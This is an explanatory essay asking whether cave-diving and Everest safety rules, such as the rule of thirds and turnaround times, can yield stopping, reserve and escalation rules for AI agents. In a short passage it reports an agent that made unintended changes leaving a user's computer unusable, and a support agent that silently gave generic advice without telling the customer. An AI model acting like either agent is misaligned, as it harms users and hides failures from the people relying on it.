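# From Accident Reviews to Operating Rules for AI Agents: What Cave Diving and Mountaineering Can and Cannot Teach

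## What is being compared, and what would count as a successful transfer?

Cave divers and high-altitude mountaineers have drawn safety rules from accident reports. They looked for what past deaths had in common and wrote instructions short enough to remember under stress, such as turning back with two thirds of the gas left or at a fixed hour. Companies now give long tasks to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Like divers and climbers, agents run out of resources, continue past the point where they should stop, and sometimes do damage. It is an open question whether the same method could produce workable rules for how much of its budget an agent should hold back, when it should abandon a task, and when it should call in a person.

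A diver is a few hundred metres inside a flooded cave. The cylinders started at 210 bar and the gauge now reads 140, so two thirds of the gas remains. Nothing has gone wrong, the water is clear and the passage continues, but the diver turns round.

Now suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. It has spent 200 dollars of its 250-dollar budget and copied half the records. At that rate, the other half will cost another 200 dollars. If the agent carries on, it will run out of money with about five eighths of the records moved. If it stops now, the company will have customer records in two databases. The agent could undo the copying, but that costs money too, and nobody worked out beforehand how much.

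### How an agent works, and what it can run out of

An agent is built around a model, a program that reads text and produces more text. The model cannot access a database by itself, so it works through a harness, ordinary software that connects it to tools such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account, counts what it spends, and can stop it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this layer scaffolding. In the migration, the harness first sends the model the task and a list of the tools. The model writes a request, such as to count the rows in the old customer table. The harness runs the count, adds the answer to the text so far and sends everything back for the model to write its next request. This cycle may repeat for thousands of steps. A run is one attempt at one task, from first step to last.

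Model and harness are separate parts that people combine freely. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, describes it running both in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in that of Devin, another company's coding agent. A rule can therefore go in either part. Someone can write "stop at 200 dollars" into the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply, or write it into the harness, which tracks the spending and ends the run at the limit.

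An agent can run out of more kinds of supplies than a diver can. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token, so tokens and money tend to run down together. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. When the record of a long run outgrows it, the harness has to cut or summarise the older part, and an instruction from the start of the run may be lost. An agent can also run out of time, for example when the company needs its database back by Monday. Ezell and colleagues count tight budgets of compute, money, time or tokens among the circumstances that can contribute to a failure.

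Permissions are an odder case because an agent doesn't use them up, though it can lack one it needs or hold more than the task requires. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. The attention of whoever reviews the agent's requests is also limited, but no meter shows how much is left. A person who approves forty database commands in an hour probably reads the first few more closely than the last few.

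A diver knows when a cylinder is empty, but an AI agent can run out of a resource without visibly stopping. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history and falls back on generic advice when the ordering system limits the number of lookups. The customer may never learn that the agent couldn't check their order history.

The tasks that AI agents can complete have quickly grown longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Recent models can finish tasks that would take a person days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account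 in The Information that puts the length at about a work week. The length doubles about every 3.6 months.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent spends working alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizons are also uncertain. The human times for METR's newer tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal noted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time was steady but the horizons could be systematically off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon reported as one work week could be about two days or more than two weeks. A tenfold increase also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in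 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is about ordinary work, which is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

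One of METR's smaller findings may matter more for stopping rules than the headline result. An agent running the older model GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Halting it wastes good work if the task is one it always completes, whereas halting at the first step would save the whole budget if the task is one it always fails. Early in a run, the amount spent could be the same in both cases.

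### The vocabulary of stopping

An *incident review* is a structured study of what happened in one or more accidents and why. Scuba Diving magazine ran a short one on a cave diver it called Bill, who lost the guideline, the cord that leads back to the entrance. Bill tied a reel to the wall, searched, and found the line, but the search used too much gas. The recovery team found the body a few hundred feet from the exit, with working equipment and empty tanks. Exley's *Basic Cave Diving* opens each of its ten chapters with a real accident, analyses it, and sets out the procedure that might have prevented it.

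Reviewers can do the same for many deaths at once. *Thirty years of American cave diving fatalities* (Potts, Buzzacott and Denoble, 2016) traces each death of a trained diver back through four steps. In a typical chain, stirred-up silt hid the way, and the diver got lost, ran out of gas and drowned. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar chain for agents. It runs from how developers built the system, through the circumstances of the task, to an error in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. They define an incident as an event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm.

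A review should yield an *operating rule*, a short instruction, fixed in advance, for what to do when a stated condition comes true. The thirds rule, one of five that cave-diving courses teach, is the model case. It sets a *reserve*, a part of the supply that the diver may not use to reach the goal, and a *turn point*, the amount used at which the diver must start back. With 210 bar at the start, the turn point comes after 70 and the reserve is the last 70. Potts and colleagues explain that a diver who loses half the remaining gas at the farthest point still has 70 bar, as much as the way in used. If one diver in a pair loses their whole supply there, the other's 140 bar will take both out at 70 each, but leaves no gas for a search like Bill's.

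Climbers set their limit by time. Before the climb, they choose a *turnaround time*, such as two in the afternoon, when the party must start down whether or not it has reached the top, even with the summit in view.

The corresponding term for agents is an *abort criterion*, a condition under which the agent must end its attempt, such as the same command failing five times with the same error. In an *escalation*, the agent keeps its attempt open but passes a decision to a person or another authority before acting. The migration agent escalates if it asks the database's owner for approval before switching off the old system.

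Any such rule can go wrong in two ways. A *false stop* halts an attempt that would have ended well. For example, the harness cuts off the migration when another ten dollars would have finished it. A *missed stop* fails to halt an attempt that ends badly. For example, the agent continues even though the record counts in the two databases disagree, and customer records are missing from the new system.

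A successful transfer has to limit both missed stops and false stops, since an agent that never starts anything never misses a stop. Suppose that, when a rule's condition comes true, a share *p* of runs would end badly if they continued. Let *M* be the average loss from a missed stop and *F* the average loss from a false one. Stopping is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). For a diver, *F* is a spoiled afternoon and *M* is a life, so turning back makes sense even at a very small risk. For an agent looking up cheap flights, the two losses may be about equal, which puts the threshold at one half. For an agent working on a payroll database, *M* might be a thousand times *F*, which lowers the threshold to about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that stopping does no harm of its own, which may not be true in cases like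 the half-finished migration.

A rule from cave diving or mountaineering would then count as transferred if it reduces the damage agents do by enough to outweigh the good work it cuts short. It should also work better than a simple spending cap, which anyone could propose without studying diving accidents. A transfer could also succeed in part. Holding a reserve may be a good idea for an agent even if a third is the wrong fraction. And reviewing failures one by one might produce useful rules for agents that don't resemble any diving rule.

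### Five conditions that may make the original rules work

If the divers' and climbers' rules do save lives, five features of caves and mountains may explain why. Each hypothesis might hold for some AI agents and tasks but not for others.

One hypothesis is that a reserve is meaningful only where the supply is finite and somebody can see how much is left. A diver's gas only decreases during a dive, and a gauge shows what remains. An agent's harness can count tokens and dollars at least as exactly, but it can't measure how much attention a reviewer has left. An operator can also add to an agent's budget in the middle of a run, while nobody can add to the gas of a diver at the far end of a cave.

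The rule of thirds also assumes that the diver can predict how much gas the way out will take. A diver who uses seventy bar going in will need seventy bar to get out, as long as nothing slows the diver down. Potts and colleagues warn that the rule may not leave enough gas for delays such as silt, entanglement or getting stuck in a narrow passage. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to swimming out is *rollback*, which means restoring a system to the state it was in before the agent acted. Rollback can take almost no effort, as with a text file that has a saved earlier version, or be impossible, as with an email that has been sent. The migration lies somewhere in between, and the effort needed to reverse it may change with every record that customers edit in the meantime.

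Divers and climbers also decide early, before their judgement fails. Depth and thin air both impair thinking, and a nearby summit tempts even a clear-headed climber. This reason carries over to an agent only if its choices get worse as a run goes on, perhaps because early instructions have dropped out of the context window, or because it keeps patching a plan it ought to abandon. If an agent chooses as well at step 900 as at step 1, the argument favours deciding later, because by then the run has turned up facts about the database that nobody had when they wrote the rule, and a fixed rule ignores them.

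Divers and agents also differ in who gets hurt. A diver who stays too long may drown, while the losses from a botched migration fall on the company and its customers. How much this matters depends on why divers obey their limits. If they obey because they fear death, agents need a substitute, and the obvious one is a harness that enforces the limit. If they obey because of drill and habit, training might work for a model as well. Fear is not enough by itself, since Potts and colleagues found trained divers among those who had broken the thirds rule and died.

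The last candidate is that causes recur from case to case. The same review covers 67 trained cave divers who died in the United States between 1985 and 2015. Of these, 41 drowned, 28 of them after running out of gas. The human body and the caves hardly changed in those thirty years, so a lesson from an early death could still protect a diver at the end of them. Agents change much faster. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks at the edge of a model's ability grow about tenfold in a year, and a review of last year's failures concerns models that many users have already replaced. Ezell and colleagues expect the most common faults in how developers build agents to shift over time. Causes in an agent's surroundings may last longer. For example, an account with permission to delete a company's live database is a hazard whichever model is using it.

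## How did cave divers turn accident reports into five rules, and did the rules work?

Diving accidents in Florida's flooded caves around 1970 had recurring causes. *Homage to a Legend* (Dwyer, 2022) describes the usual sequence. Divers with ordinary open-water training swam into a cave entrance for a quick look, with one small tank, a weak torch and no guideline. Their fins stirred up the clay floor, and when they turned round they couldn't see the way out. More than 300 people died in the state's underwater caves between 1960 and the 1980s, 26 of them in 1974. The state began dynamiting entrances shut and considered outlawing cave diving.

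Sheck Exley, a high-school maths teacher and the first person to log a thousand cave dives, wanted to find out what was killing cave divers. He had nearly died himself as a teenager. After he and a partner got tangled in their guideline, he dived without one later the same day at Peacock Springs. He went about 400 feet in, alone, with a partly empty tank and a failing torch, and on the way back all the passages looked alike. He escaped through a crack in the ceiling with only a few minutes of air left. The tangle had taught him that lines are dangerous, which is true, but diving without one nearly killed him. Comparing many accidents gives some protection against relying too much on the lesson of one.

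### From accidents to rules

*American Cave Diving Fatalities 1969-2007* (Buzzacott, Zeigler and colleagues, 2009) traces the early counting to David Desautels of the National Association for Cave Diving, who had collected details of 155 deaths in caves and sinkholes by about 1972. In 1973 Exley founded the Cave Diving Section of the National Speleological Society (NSS-CDS), which began its own file of deaths that year. His 46-page book, *Basic Cave Diving: A Blueprint for Survival* (1979), used such cases to teach. Each chapter opened with an accident, and Exley changed the victims' names and checked the accident for departures from accepted procedure.

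This only works if there is an accepted procedure to check against. Early explorers had learned to run a line, stay off the floor and save air for the exit, mostly by surviving their own mistakes. Exley had proposed the rule of thirds by 1968, at least eleven years before the book. The accidents gave divers a reason to put that rule ahead of other sensible habits, and a way to persuade people who had never come close to drowning. Anyone reviewing the failures of AI agents has much less accepted practice to check against.

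Exley closed the book with ten recommendations, which X-Ray Mag's *Exley's 'Blueprint' Available for Free* reprints. Four are specific: run a continuous guideline, plan the air supply by thirds, avoid deep diving, and carry at least three lights. The rest are broader. They include avoiding panic, avoiding silt, practising emergency procedures, and never letting overconfidence excuse a violation. By that year the training agencies had agreed on a shorter list. They accepted that most accidents involved divers who had no continuous guideline, used more than a third of their gas on the way in, or went too deep for the gas they were breathing. In 1984 they added two more rules, that everyone entering a cave should have cave training and that each diver should carry three lights.

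Reviewers traced all of the first 194 deaths to the three original causes and identified the two later causes from 248 deaths, according to Bozanic's *Compilation of Technical Diving Incident Database*. The agencies then rebuilt their courses. They required divers to use guidelines and set a depth limit of 150 feet, because nitrogen dulls the mind of anyone breathing ordinary air at depth. According to Bozanic's *Why Divers Die* (2012), depth was the main cause of death among experienced cave divers before helium mixtures became easy to get. The current rule sets the limit according to the gas the diver breathes.

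A score of 194 out of 194 should raise some suspicion, because most of these divers had no cave training and had done nearly everything wrong. Almost any list of good practice would have fitted their deaths. NSS-CDS's *Accident Analysis*, a set of case reports from 1986, covers two double drownings at Morrison Spring. The reviewer notes that the pair who died in February broke all the rules, and concedes that only certified cave divers really knew them. The pair who died in August broke the rules on light, line, air and training, and showed poor judgement. Nobody can tell from deaths like these which of the rules mattered most.

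The five rules that lasted are easier to check than the rest of Exley's ten. A second diver can check each one by looking at a gauge, a line, a depth reading, a certificate or a set of lights, but can't check for overconfidence this way. However, the shorter list leaves out silt, which later turned out to be the most common reason trained divers got lost.

### Coding a death in four steps

Checking an accident against a list of rules shows what the diver failed to do, but that may have little to do with how the diver died. Researchers at Divers Alert Network (DAN), a diving-safety organisation, instead start with the official cause of death and work backwards to the circumstance just before it, the harmful action that produced that circumstance, and the trigger for that action. DAN's *Dive Safety* describes a similar sequence, under slightly different names, for nearly 1,000 recreational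 diving deaths. It focuses mainly on triggers, because a diver who recognises one may still be able to deal with it.

In one of the 1986 reports, for example, a man with no cave training swam past a warning sign into Royal Springs Cave in Florida on 8 October, while two companions stayed in open water. The cave is extremely silty and has no current to clear the water. He got lost, perhaps within 15 feet of the entrance, and ran out of air. A reviewer working backwards would list drowning as the cause of death, running out of gas as the circumstance, and getting lost as the harmful action. The trigger is harder to identify. Silt probably hid the exit, but the report doesn't mention a guideline, so a reviewer might put down "no line" instead. The lesson would then be about what to carry rather than how to swim.

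Buzzacott and colleagues built their categories from the cases. After 50 pilot files they had 2 causes of death, 3 circumstances, 8 harmful actions and 14 triggers, and they added a category whenever a death fitted none of these. They added the last one at the 244th case, for a total of 5 causes, 7 circumstances, 21 actions and 25 triggers. The next 129 deaths all fitted the existing categories, which is decent evidence that people die in caves in a limited number of ways. Anyone compiling agent failures could also check whether new cases stop needing new categories.

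Two reviewers coded 316 of the deaths separately. They agreed on the cause of death in 94% of cases and on the harmful action in 72%, but on which of the five rules the diver had broken in only 52%, and on whether the breach had directly contributed to the death in 61%. They settled their differences afterwards, but the low figures mean that the files often don't contain the answer. Lippmann (2025) used a similar chain of events to code 430 deaths in *A Temporal Comparison of 50 Years of Australian Scuba Diving Fatalities*, and warns that some of the judgements are speculative because many of the accidents had no witnesses.

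### Which rules the dead had broken

Buzzacott and colleagues coded 368 deaths, including those of 74 divers known to have cave training. Potts and colleagues later used the same four steps to analyze the deaths of 67 trained divers, some of whom were also in the earlier set.

| Rule | Agreed by | Buzzacott and colleagues, 368 deaths: broke the rule | Breach contributed | Potts and colleagues, 67 trained divers: broke the rule | Breach contributed |
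|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at one third of the gas | 1979 | 152 | 109 | 14 | 11 |
| Continuous guideline | 1979 | 162 | 87 | 8 | 7 |
| Safe depth for the gas | 1979 | 25 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Cave training | 1984 | 208 | 127 | – | – |
| Three lights | 1984 | 167 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The text of the Potts paper gives 20 as the number of divers who broke the thirds rule, but the 14 above comes from the paper's table, where the counts for the two halves of the period add up to the total. The training figures also need care, because Buzzacott and colleagues counted missing training as a contributing factor only when another broken rule had also contributed.

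Of the 67 trained divers, 27 had broken at least one of the four rules that training alone doesn't satisfy, and 40 had broken none. Breaking the thirds rule contributed to 11 deaths, more than breaking any of the other three. Ten of those 11 divers ran out of gas, but so did 19 of the other 56, for example after getting stuck or tangled in line. A breach of the thirds rule therefore played no part in about two thirds of the cases where trained divers ran out of gas, which is why Potts and colleagues warned about delays.

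Some deaths happened despite a safeguard. In 1976, after an experienced diver took a fatal wrong turn at Peacock Springs, Lewis Holtzendorff made duct-tape arrows to mark the way out along a guideline. Plastic arrows came later. Two divers in the Potts study apparently didn't trust the arrows, swam further into the cave and died. Their partners followed the arrows and survived.

The lights rule has the weakest evidence behind it. Of 167 divers who broke it, the reviewers thought the breach had contributed to three deaths. Buzzacott and colleagues note that the files rarely show whether another light would have saved someone, so the rule may do more than the count suggests. Untrained divers, though, may be safer with no light at all. According to Dwyer, those without one usually survived because they turned back where the daylight ended. Ginnie Springs, a Florida resort, therefore had a "no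 light" rule to keep people out of its caves. In August 1986 the caretaker caught three untrained divers with lights, but they waited until nobody was around, went in, and drowned.

### Did the rules save lives?

People in the sport have little doubt that the rules worked. The NOAA Diving Manual, from the US government's ocean agency, says the five rules have "been shown to be effective in preventing most accidents in underwater caves". X-Ray Mag says Exley's book undoubtedly saved lives, and cites Lamar Hires, who had not realised that a person could die in a cave until he read it. Deaths did fall over the thirty years that Potts and colleagues studied. They counted 161 in total, and the annual number dropped from eight to fewer than three.

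Nearly everything about that fall could have another explanation. Deaths of untrained divers fell from 66 in the first fifteen years to 23 in the second, while deaths of trained divers rose slightly, from 30 to 37. The entire improvement was therefore among people who had never taken the course. The trained share of the dead doubled, from 31% to 62%, mainly because fewer untrained divers died, so the doubling doesn't show that training had stopped working.

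Nobody knows how many cave dives trained people made in each period, so we can't tell whether 37 deaths is worse than 30. The number of trained divers probably grew a lot. In an earlier count, *Cave Divers Are Mortal!*, Bozanic (2005) put the trained share at about 5% for 1973 to 1987 and nearly 30% for 1988 to 2004. His first explanation was that more people were getting trained. He also blamed ageing divers, holidaymakers who dived once or twice a year, new equipment, and regulars who dived several times a week and had begun to skip their checks.

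The timing of the deaths is also weak evidence of whether the rules worked. Deaths peaked in the mid-1970s, several years before the book came out and the agencies had their list of three. But divers had been sharing the main ideas in manuals and safety seminars since the late 1960s, so the rules could have started working before anyone numbered them. The record is also unreliable. Dwyer reports that Florida lost 20 to 30 cave divers a year through the late 1980s, which is inconsistent with about eight deaths a year in the whole country.

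During the same years, landowners turned untrained divers away, and the three caves with the most deaths came to admit only trained ones. In Australia, cave-diving deaths almost stopped after divers set up a national association in 1973, but the popular caves also began restricting entry to trained divers. Equipment improved as well. Many early victims in Florida may not have had a pressure gauge. Among Australian scuba divers generally, the share of deaths in which the diver had run out of gas fell from 30% before 2000 to 25% afterwards, and Lippmann credits both training and better gauges. Buzzacott and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the American decline.

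The better evidence for the thirds rule is an estimate of what would have happened if divers had followed it. Of 211 divers who ran out of gas, 67 had started with too little for the dive they made, and Buzzacott and colleagues judged that 65 of them should have had enough to get out if they had turned back after using a third of it. The estimate leaves out the 93 who got lost, for whom the rule may or may not have left enough gas. Among the divers who died, 60% of the untrained had no continuous guideline, compared with 12% of the trained. This suggests that trained divers do as they were taught, but it doesn't give the death rate with or without a line.

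These two rules very likely saved lives, since a diver in zero visibility needs both a line and something to breathe, but how many is unknown. The fall in deaths among untrained divers probably owes more to the training rule, which landowners could enforce at the gate without relying on divers' self-restraint.

The five rules also fit some modern dives badly because they don't cover scooters or rebreathers. If a scooter, a hand-held motor that pulls the diver along, breaks down at the far end of the cave, the swim out takes longer and uses more gas than the ride in. A rebreather recycles exhaled gas, so the supply lasts much longer, but the mixture can become dangerous while plenty of gas remains. Potts and colleagues found scooters in 6 of the 30 earlier deaths of trained divers and 11 of the 37 later ones. Deaths on closed-circuit rebreathers rose from one to seven. Both increases could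 be due to chance.

NSS-CDS's *Cave Diving Fatality* (2026) describes a death in Florida's Twin Cave in March 2025, in a team of three using both. More than a thousand feet in, the second diver suddenly stopped swimming in a narrow passage and his feet rose to the ceiling. The third diver took his hand in the silt but then lost contact with him. None of the five rules covers this situation. NSS-CDS acknowledges that accident reviews had not kept up with twenty years of changes in the sport, and has re-formed its Accident Analysis Committee to catch up.

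### The objection from hindsight

Some divers think accident reviews shouldn't start by asking which rule the victims broke. A reviewer who starts there, already knowing how the dive ended, will usually find a broken rule, and the review then ends without explaining why competent people did what they did. The Human Diver's *Analysis from a Human Factors Perspective* (2025) makes this case by re-examining two deaths in a Mexican cave. Human factors is the study of how tasks, surroundings and other people affect what someone does.

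In December 2004, two teams of fully certified cave divers entered the cave at Cenote Calimba, near Tulum. The first team, of five, laid short connecting lines and markers between the permanent lines, and the second team, of four, planned to use them. On the way out, the second team reached a marker pointing to the exit at one of the junctions and went the opposite way. The survivors remembered the marker but couldn't explain the turn. The team swam on for more than 400 metres, past at least four arrows pointing the other way, while one of them took photographs. They turned back at the end of the line. Two of them surfaced with 13 and 35 bar left, after sharing gas. The other two died about 75 metres from the exit with empty cylinders.

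The Human Diver calls the sort of verdict that blames divers for not following the line or not paying enough attention "depressingly common". In another report on a cave-diving accident, it suggests asking instead, "How did it make sense for them to do what THEY did?" At Calimba, the answer includes a complicated route, a leader busy with a camera, and teammates who didn't challenge him. Nobody had objected beforehand to a plan in which two large teams shared the same lines and markers.

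This is a fair criticism of the 1986 checklists, and of any study that counts broken rules in fatal dives without knowing how often divers break them and survive. It applies less well to the later work. Potts and colleagues found no broken rule in 40 of 67 cases, so looking for a broken rule doesn't guarantee finding one. Around the start of 2014, Rob Neto, then safety officer of the National Association for Cave Diving, found that a member of a fauna-count team had the right training and seemed to have broken none of the guidelines. The first reviewer of the Calimba accident, an NSS-CDS safety officer, looked beyond the wrong turn and listed factors including too many people in too small a cave, dependence on a guide, the camera, and the shared equipment, most of which the golden rules don't forbid.

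A rule also has to be usable during the dive. "Speak up if the plan worries you" is good advice for the briefing, and might have saved two lives at Calimba, but it gives a frightened diver no number to check on a gauge. A human-factors review is better at finding conditions to change before the dive, while a short rule is for when the plan has already gone wrong. Sometimes the best change is to the cave. The second team's route home had a semi-permanent connecting line clipped on with a carabiner, and after the deaths a fixed T junction replaced it.

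## What does a turnaround time do on Everest?

A turnaround time requires only a watch, which is even less equipment than the thirds rule needs. People usually argue for it by citing a day in 1996 when two expeditions on Mount Everest kept climbing past the turnaround time they had set. Everest also has a record of the people who came back, which cave diving lacks. That record supports turning back early but gives less support to the particular hour the 1996 expeditions chose.

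### 10 May 1996

Shortly before midnight on 9 May, three groups left the South Col, the highest camp on the Nepalese side, at about 7,900 metres. Rob Hall and Scott Fischer, both famous climbers, each led a group of guides, Sherpas and paying clients. The third group was a Taiwanese expedition. *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies* (Roberto, 2005) describes the plan as a tight eighteen-hour schedule in which climbers go up through the night, hope to reach the summit by midday, and return to their tents before sunset. Someone who leaves at midnight and reaches the summit at two in the afternoon has four of the eighteen hours left for the descent. A turnaround time therefore serves a similar purpose to a diver's gas reserve, but it saves daylight and bottled oxygen.

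Both leaders had settled on two o'clock, but accounts differ on what the rule required. According to *The Single Deadliest Day for Climbers on Mount Everest* (Roos, 2026), Hall told his team to turn back if they weren't on the summit by two, even if they were only a few hundred feet below it. In Roberto's version, climbers had to turn back as soon as it was clear that they couldn't reach the top by two. That version could stop a slow climber at eleven in the morning, but it depends on someone honestly predicting when the climber would reach the top.

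The climb fell behind schedule early because nobody had fixed ropes in time at two steep sections, the Balcony and the Hillary Step. Climbers bunched up there and used oxygen while they waited. Four clients turned back. Nearly everyone else, including both leaders, reached the summit after 2:00 p.m., some as late as 3:30. ExplorersWeb's *The 1996 Everest Tragedy, 30 Years Later* puts the first clouds on the upper slopes at about 3:00 and the storm at 5:00, with winds above 100 kilometres an hour. Eleven people got lost about 300 metres from their tents.

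Five people from Hall's and Fischer's teams died. Fischer collapsed on the way down. Hall stayed high on the mountain with a client, Doug Hansen, and both died there. The guide Andrew Harris disappeared, and another client, Yasuko Namba, died just outside the camp. Three members of an Indo-Tibetan Border Police expedition died on the Tibetan side in the same storm, bringing the total to eight.

Keeping to the limit would probably have saved some of the five, because a climber who started down at two had three hours before the worst of the storm. The journalist Jon Krakauer, one of Hall's clients, reached the top before two and survived, even though he waited nearly an hour for his turn on the rope at the Hillary Step and ran out of oxygen before picking up a spare tank.

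### Why the leaders did not enforce their own limit

Hall had lectured his clients on the turnaround time for weeks, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain why climbers continued past it. Roberto (2002) argues in *Lessons from Everest* that errors of individual judgement, team members' failure to speak up and an overcomplicated schedule made each other worse.

One of the errors was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. Clients had paid up to 70,000 dollars and suffered for weeks. This explanation is plausible, but another fits their behaviour equally well. A second attempt would take about the same money again and another two months, and it's reasonable to weigh that future money and time when deciding whether to turn back. Even someone who had won the trip in a raffle would find it hard to turn round an hour from the summit. Roberto also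 blames overconfidence and a run of seasons with good weather for leading the guides to underestimate a storm that was normal for the mountain.

The climbers' silence is better documented. Early in the expedition Hall told the team, "My word will be absolute law, beyond appeal." He wanted to keep clients from arguing when he ordered them down. But on summit day Hall was the one running late, and his clients had learned not to question him. Neal Beidleman, a guide on Fischer's team, had serious doubts about climbing on past midday. He kept quiet because he considered himself third in rank among the guides and was paid less than a colleague. Fischer was visibly struggling to put one foot in front of the other, but Roberto notes that nobody suggested he go down.

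The two people who could enforce the limit therefore most needed somebody else to enforce it on them. Fischer's rule let guides order climbers down, but it apparently gave nobody the job of ordering Fischer down. This bears on whether an agent should be responsible for enforcing its own stopping rule.

This account has weak points. Much of Roberto's evidence about deference comes from Krakauer's book, which other survivors contradict in their own books. ExplorersWeb points out that the witnesses were exhausted and short of oxygen, and that there was no film to check their memories against. Hindsight is also a problem. If the storm had come a day later, Hall's decision might be remembered as good judgement by a guide who had already put 39 clients on the summit.

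### When survivors and non-survivors reached the top

Elizabeth Hawley, a journalist in Kathmandu, spent four decades collecting records of Himalayan expeditions, including successful ones. Firth, Zheng and colleagues used her database in *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (2008) to study 14,138 mountaineers, of whom 192 died above base camp. Four doctors who had climbed high on Everest classified the deaths independently. All four agreed on 78% of the deaths, and they settled the rest by discussion.

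The study compares the times at which people reached the summit by the standard routes:

| | First quarter had arrived by | Half had arrived by | Three quarters had arrived by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the descent | 8 to 9 a.m. | 9 to 10 a.m. | 11 a.m. to noon |
| Died | 11 a.m. to noon | 1 to 2 p.m. | 4 to 5 p.m. |

If climbers left at midnight, the median survivor took nine or ten hours to reach the summit and the median non-survivor took thirteen or fourteen. The study doesn't give departure times, so each person's actual climbing time is unknown. It also doesn't give the death rate for each hour of arrival, which would show when the danger starts to rise.

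At least half of the people who died had reached the summit before two, so a two o'clock turnaround rule would not have stopped them. At least a quarter arrived at four or later. If everyone had followed the rule, it would therefore have turned back between a quarter and a half of those who died.

An earlier limit would stop more of the people who would otherwise die, but also more who would have survived. The study's figures allow a rough calculation for a noon limit. On the standard routes, 48 people died in 2,816 descents from the summit, or about 17 in every thousand. At least half of those 17 had arrived after noon, compared with at most a quarter of the 983 survivors, or about 246. The death rate was therefore at least 3.3% for people who arrived after noon and at most 1.1% for those who arrived earlier. A noon limit would have stopped no more than about 29 survivors for each person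 who went on to die.

Most people would accept 29 missed summits to save one life, but turning a climber back doesn't always save that climber. Of the 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres, 53 were coming down from the summit and 16 had turned back before reaching it.

A single turnaround time also doesn't account for who is climbing. Among climbers, 2.7% died on the way down from the summit, compared with 0.4% of sherpas, the study's term for hired porters and guides. Sherpas may be better acclimatised, and expeditions may hire the people who cope best with altitude. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) found that 10.5% of first-time climbers aged 60 or over who reached the summit died on the descent, compared with 1.1% of younger ones.

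### Is lateness the danger or a sign of it?

Worsening weather plays a part in only a minority of deaths on Everest, though the story of 1996 suggests that late climbers die because the weather catches them. Firth and colleagues examined 56 deaths that occurred in May between 1975 and 2006 and judged that worsening weather had played a part in 14.

Many of those who died high on the mountain had symptoms of high-altitude cerebral oedema, in which fluid leaks into the brain. Of the 94 who had been above 8,000 metres, reports describe 34 as profoundly exhausted, 21 as confused or comatose, and 12 as unable to coordinate their movements. None of the reports mentions a headache, and only three mention nausea or vomiting, although both are common signs of altitude sickness at lower elevations. Firth and colleagues suggest that people who get headaches or feel sick may turn back earlier and survive.

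If so, the climbers in most danger are those who don't feel ill. Climbers notice a headache, but they may not notice that they are confused, and fatigue may not alarm them because everybody near the summit of Everest is tired. A late arrival may therefore matter mainly as a sign of trouble that doesn't depend on how the climber feels. Firth and colleagues describe profound fatigue, reflected in late summit times, as an early symptom in climbers who later died. Another outward sign was falling behind, which 34 of the 94 had done before they collapsed or died.

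Lateness can also do harm directly. A slow climber spends longer in thin air, which gives the brain more time to swell, and may run out of bottled oxygen or daylight. Running out of bottled oxygen probably doesn't fully explain the deaths, because people who climbed without it died at similar stages of the climb. Of the 23 who died climbing without it, 11 died during the descent from the summit.

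The best precaution depends on which effect is larger. If the harm comes mainly from darkness, a party can avoid it by starting two hours earlier. But if lateness is mainly a symptom of another problem, such as illness, an early start only gets a sick climber to the summit earlier in the day, and it would be better to watch for anyone who is slower than expected. It is similarly unclear whether an agent's unusually long run causes problems or is a symptom of them.

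Queues offer a partial test, since they delay healthy and sick climbers alike. If lost time were the main danger, crowded days should be deadlier. Huey and colleagues found that two days in May 2019 accounted for 66% of that year's summit bids. On those days 1.0% of climbers died, compared with 1.2% on the other days. In 2018 nobody making a summit bid died. This is weak evidence that delay alone isn't what kills people. Climbers crowd onto the days with the best weather, which may hide the danger of queuing, and with only 11 deaths on the whole mountain in 2019, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Roos reports that four people died on 23 May 2019 after crowds and bad weather had delayed them and they had no spare oxygen.

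Paul Firth, who led the mortality study, had to make this decision himself in 2004. Harvard Gazette's *Call it his personal Everest* (2026) describes how his oxygen equipment failed during a summit attempt and he began to fall behind. He recognized the danger, stopped and gathered the group. One climber had enough oxygen to continue and became the first Norwegian woman to summit Everest. Firth took the others down. Several people died on the mountain that day, but none from his team. In this account, Firth turned back because he was falling behind, regardless of the time. A fixed turnaround time would have been the same for him and the climber he sent up.

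### Why fewer climbers now die on the way down

Everest has become safer since that first study. *Updates to Mortality on Mount Everest*, by Dodge, Zheng and colleagues, extended that study to 2024. Among climbers descending from the summit by the standard routes in spring, the death rate fell from 3.0% in 1982–2006 to 0.8% in 2007–2024.

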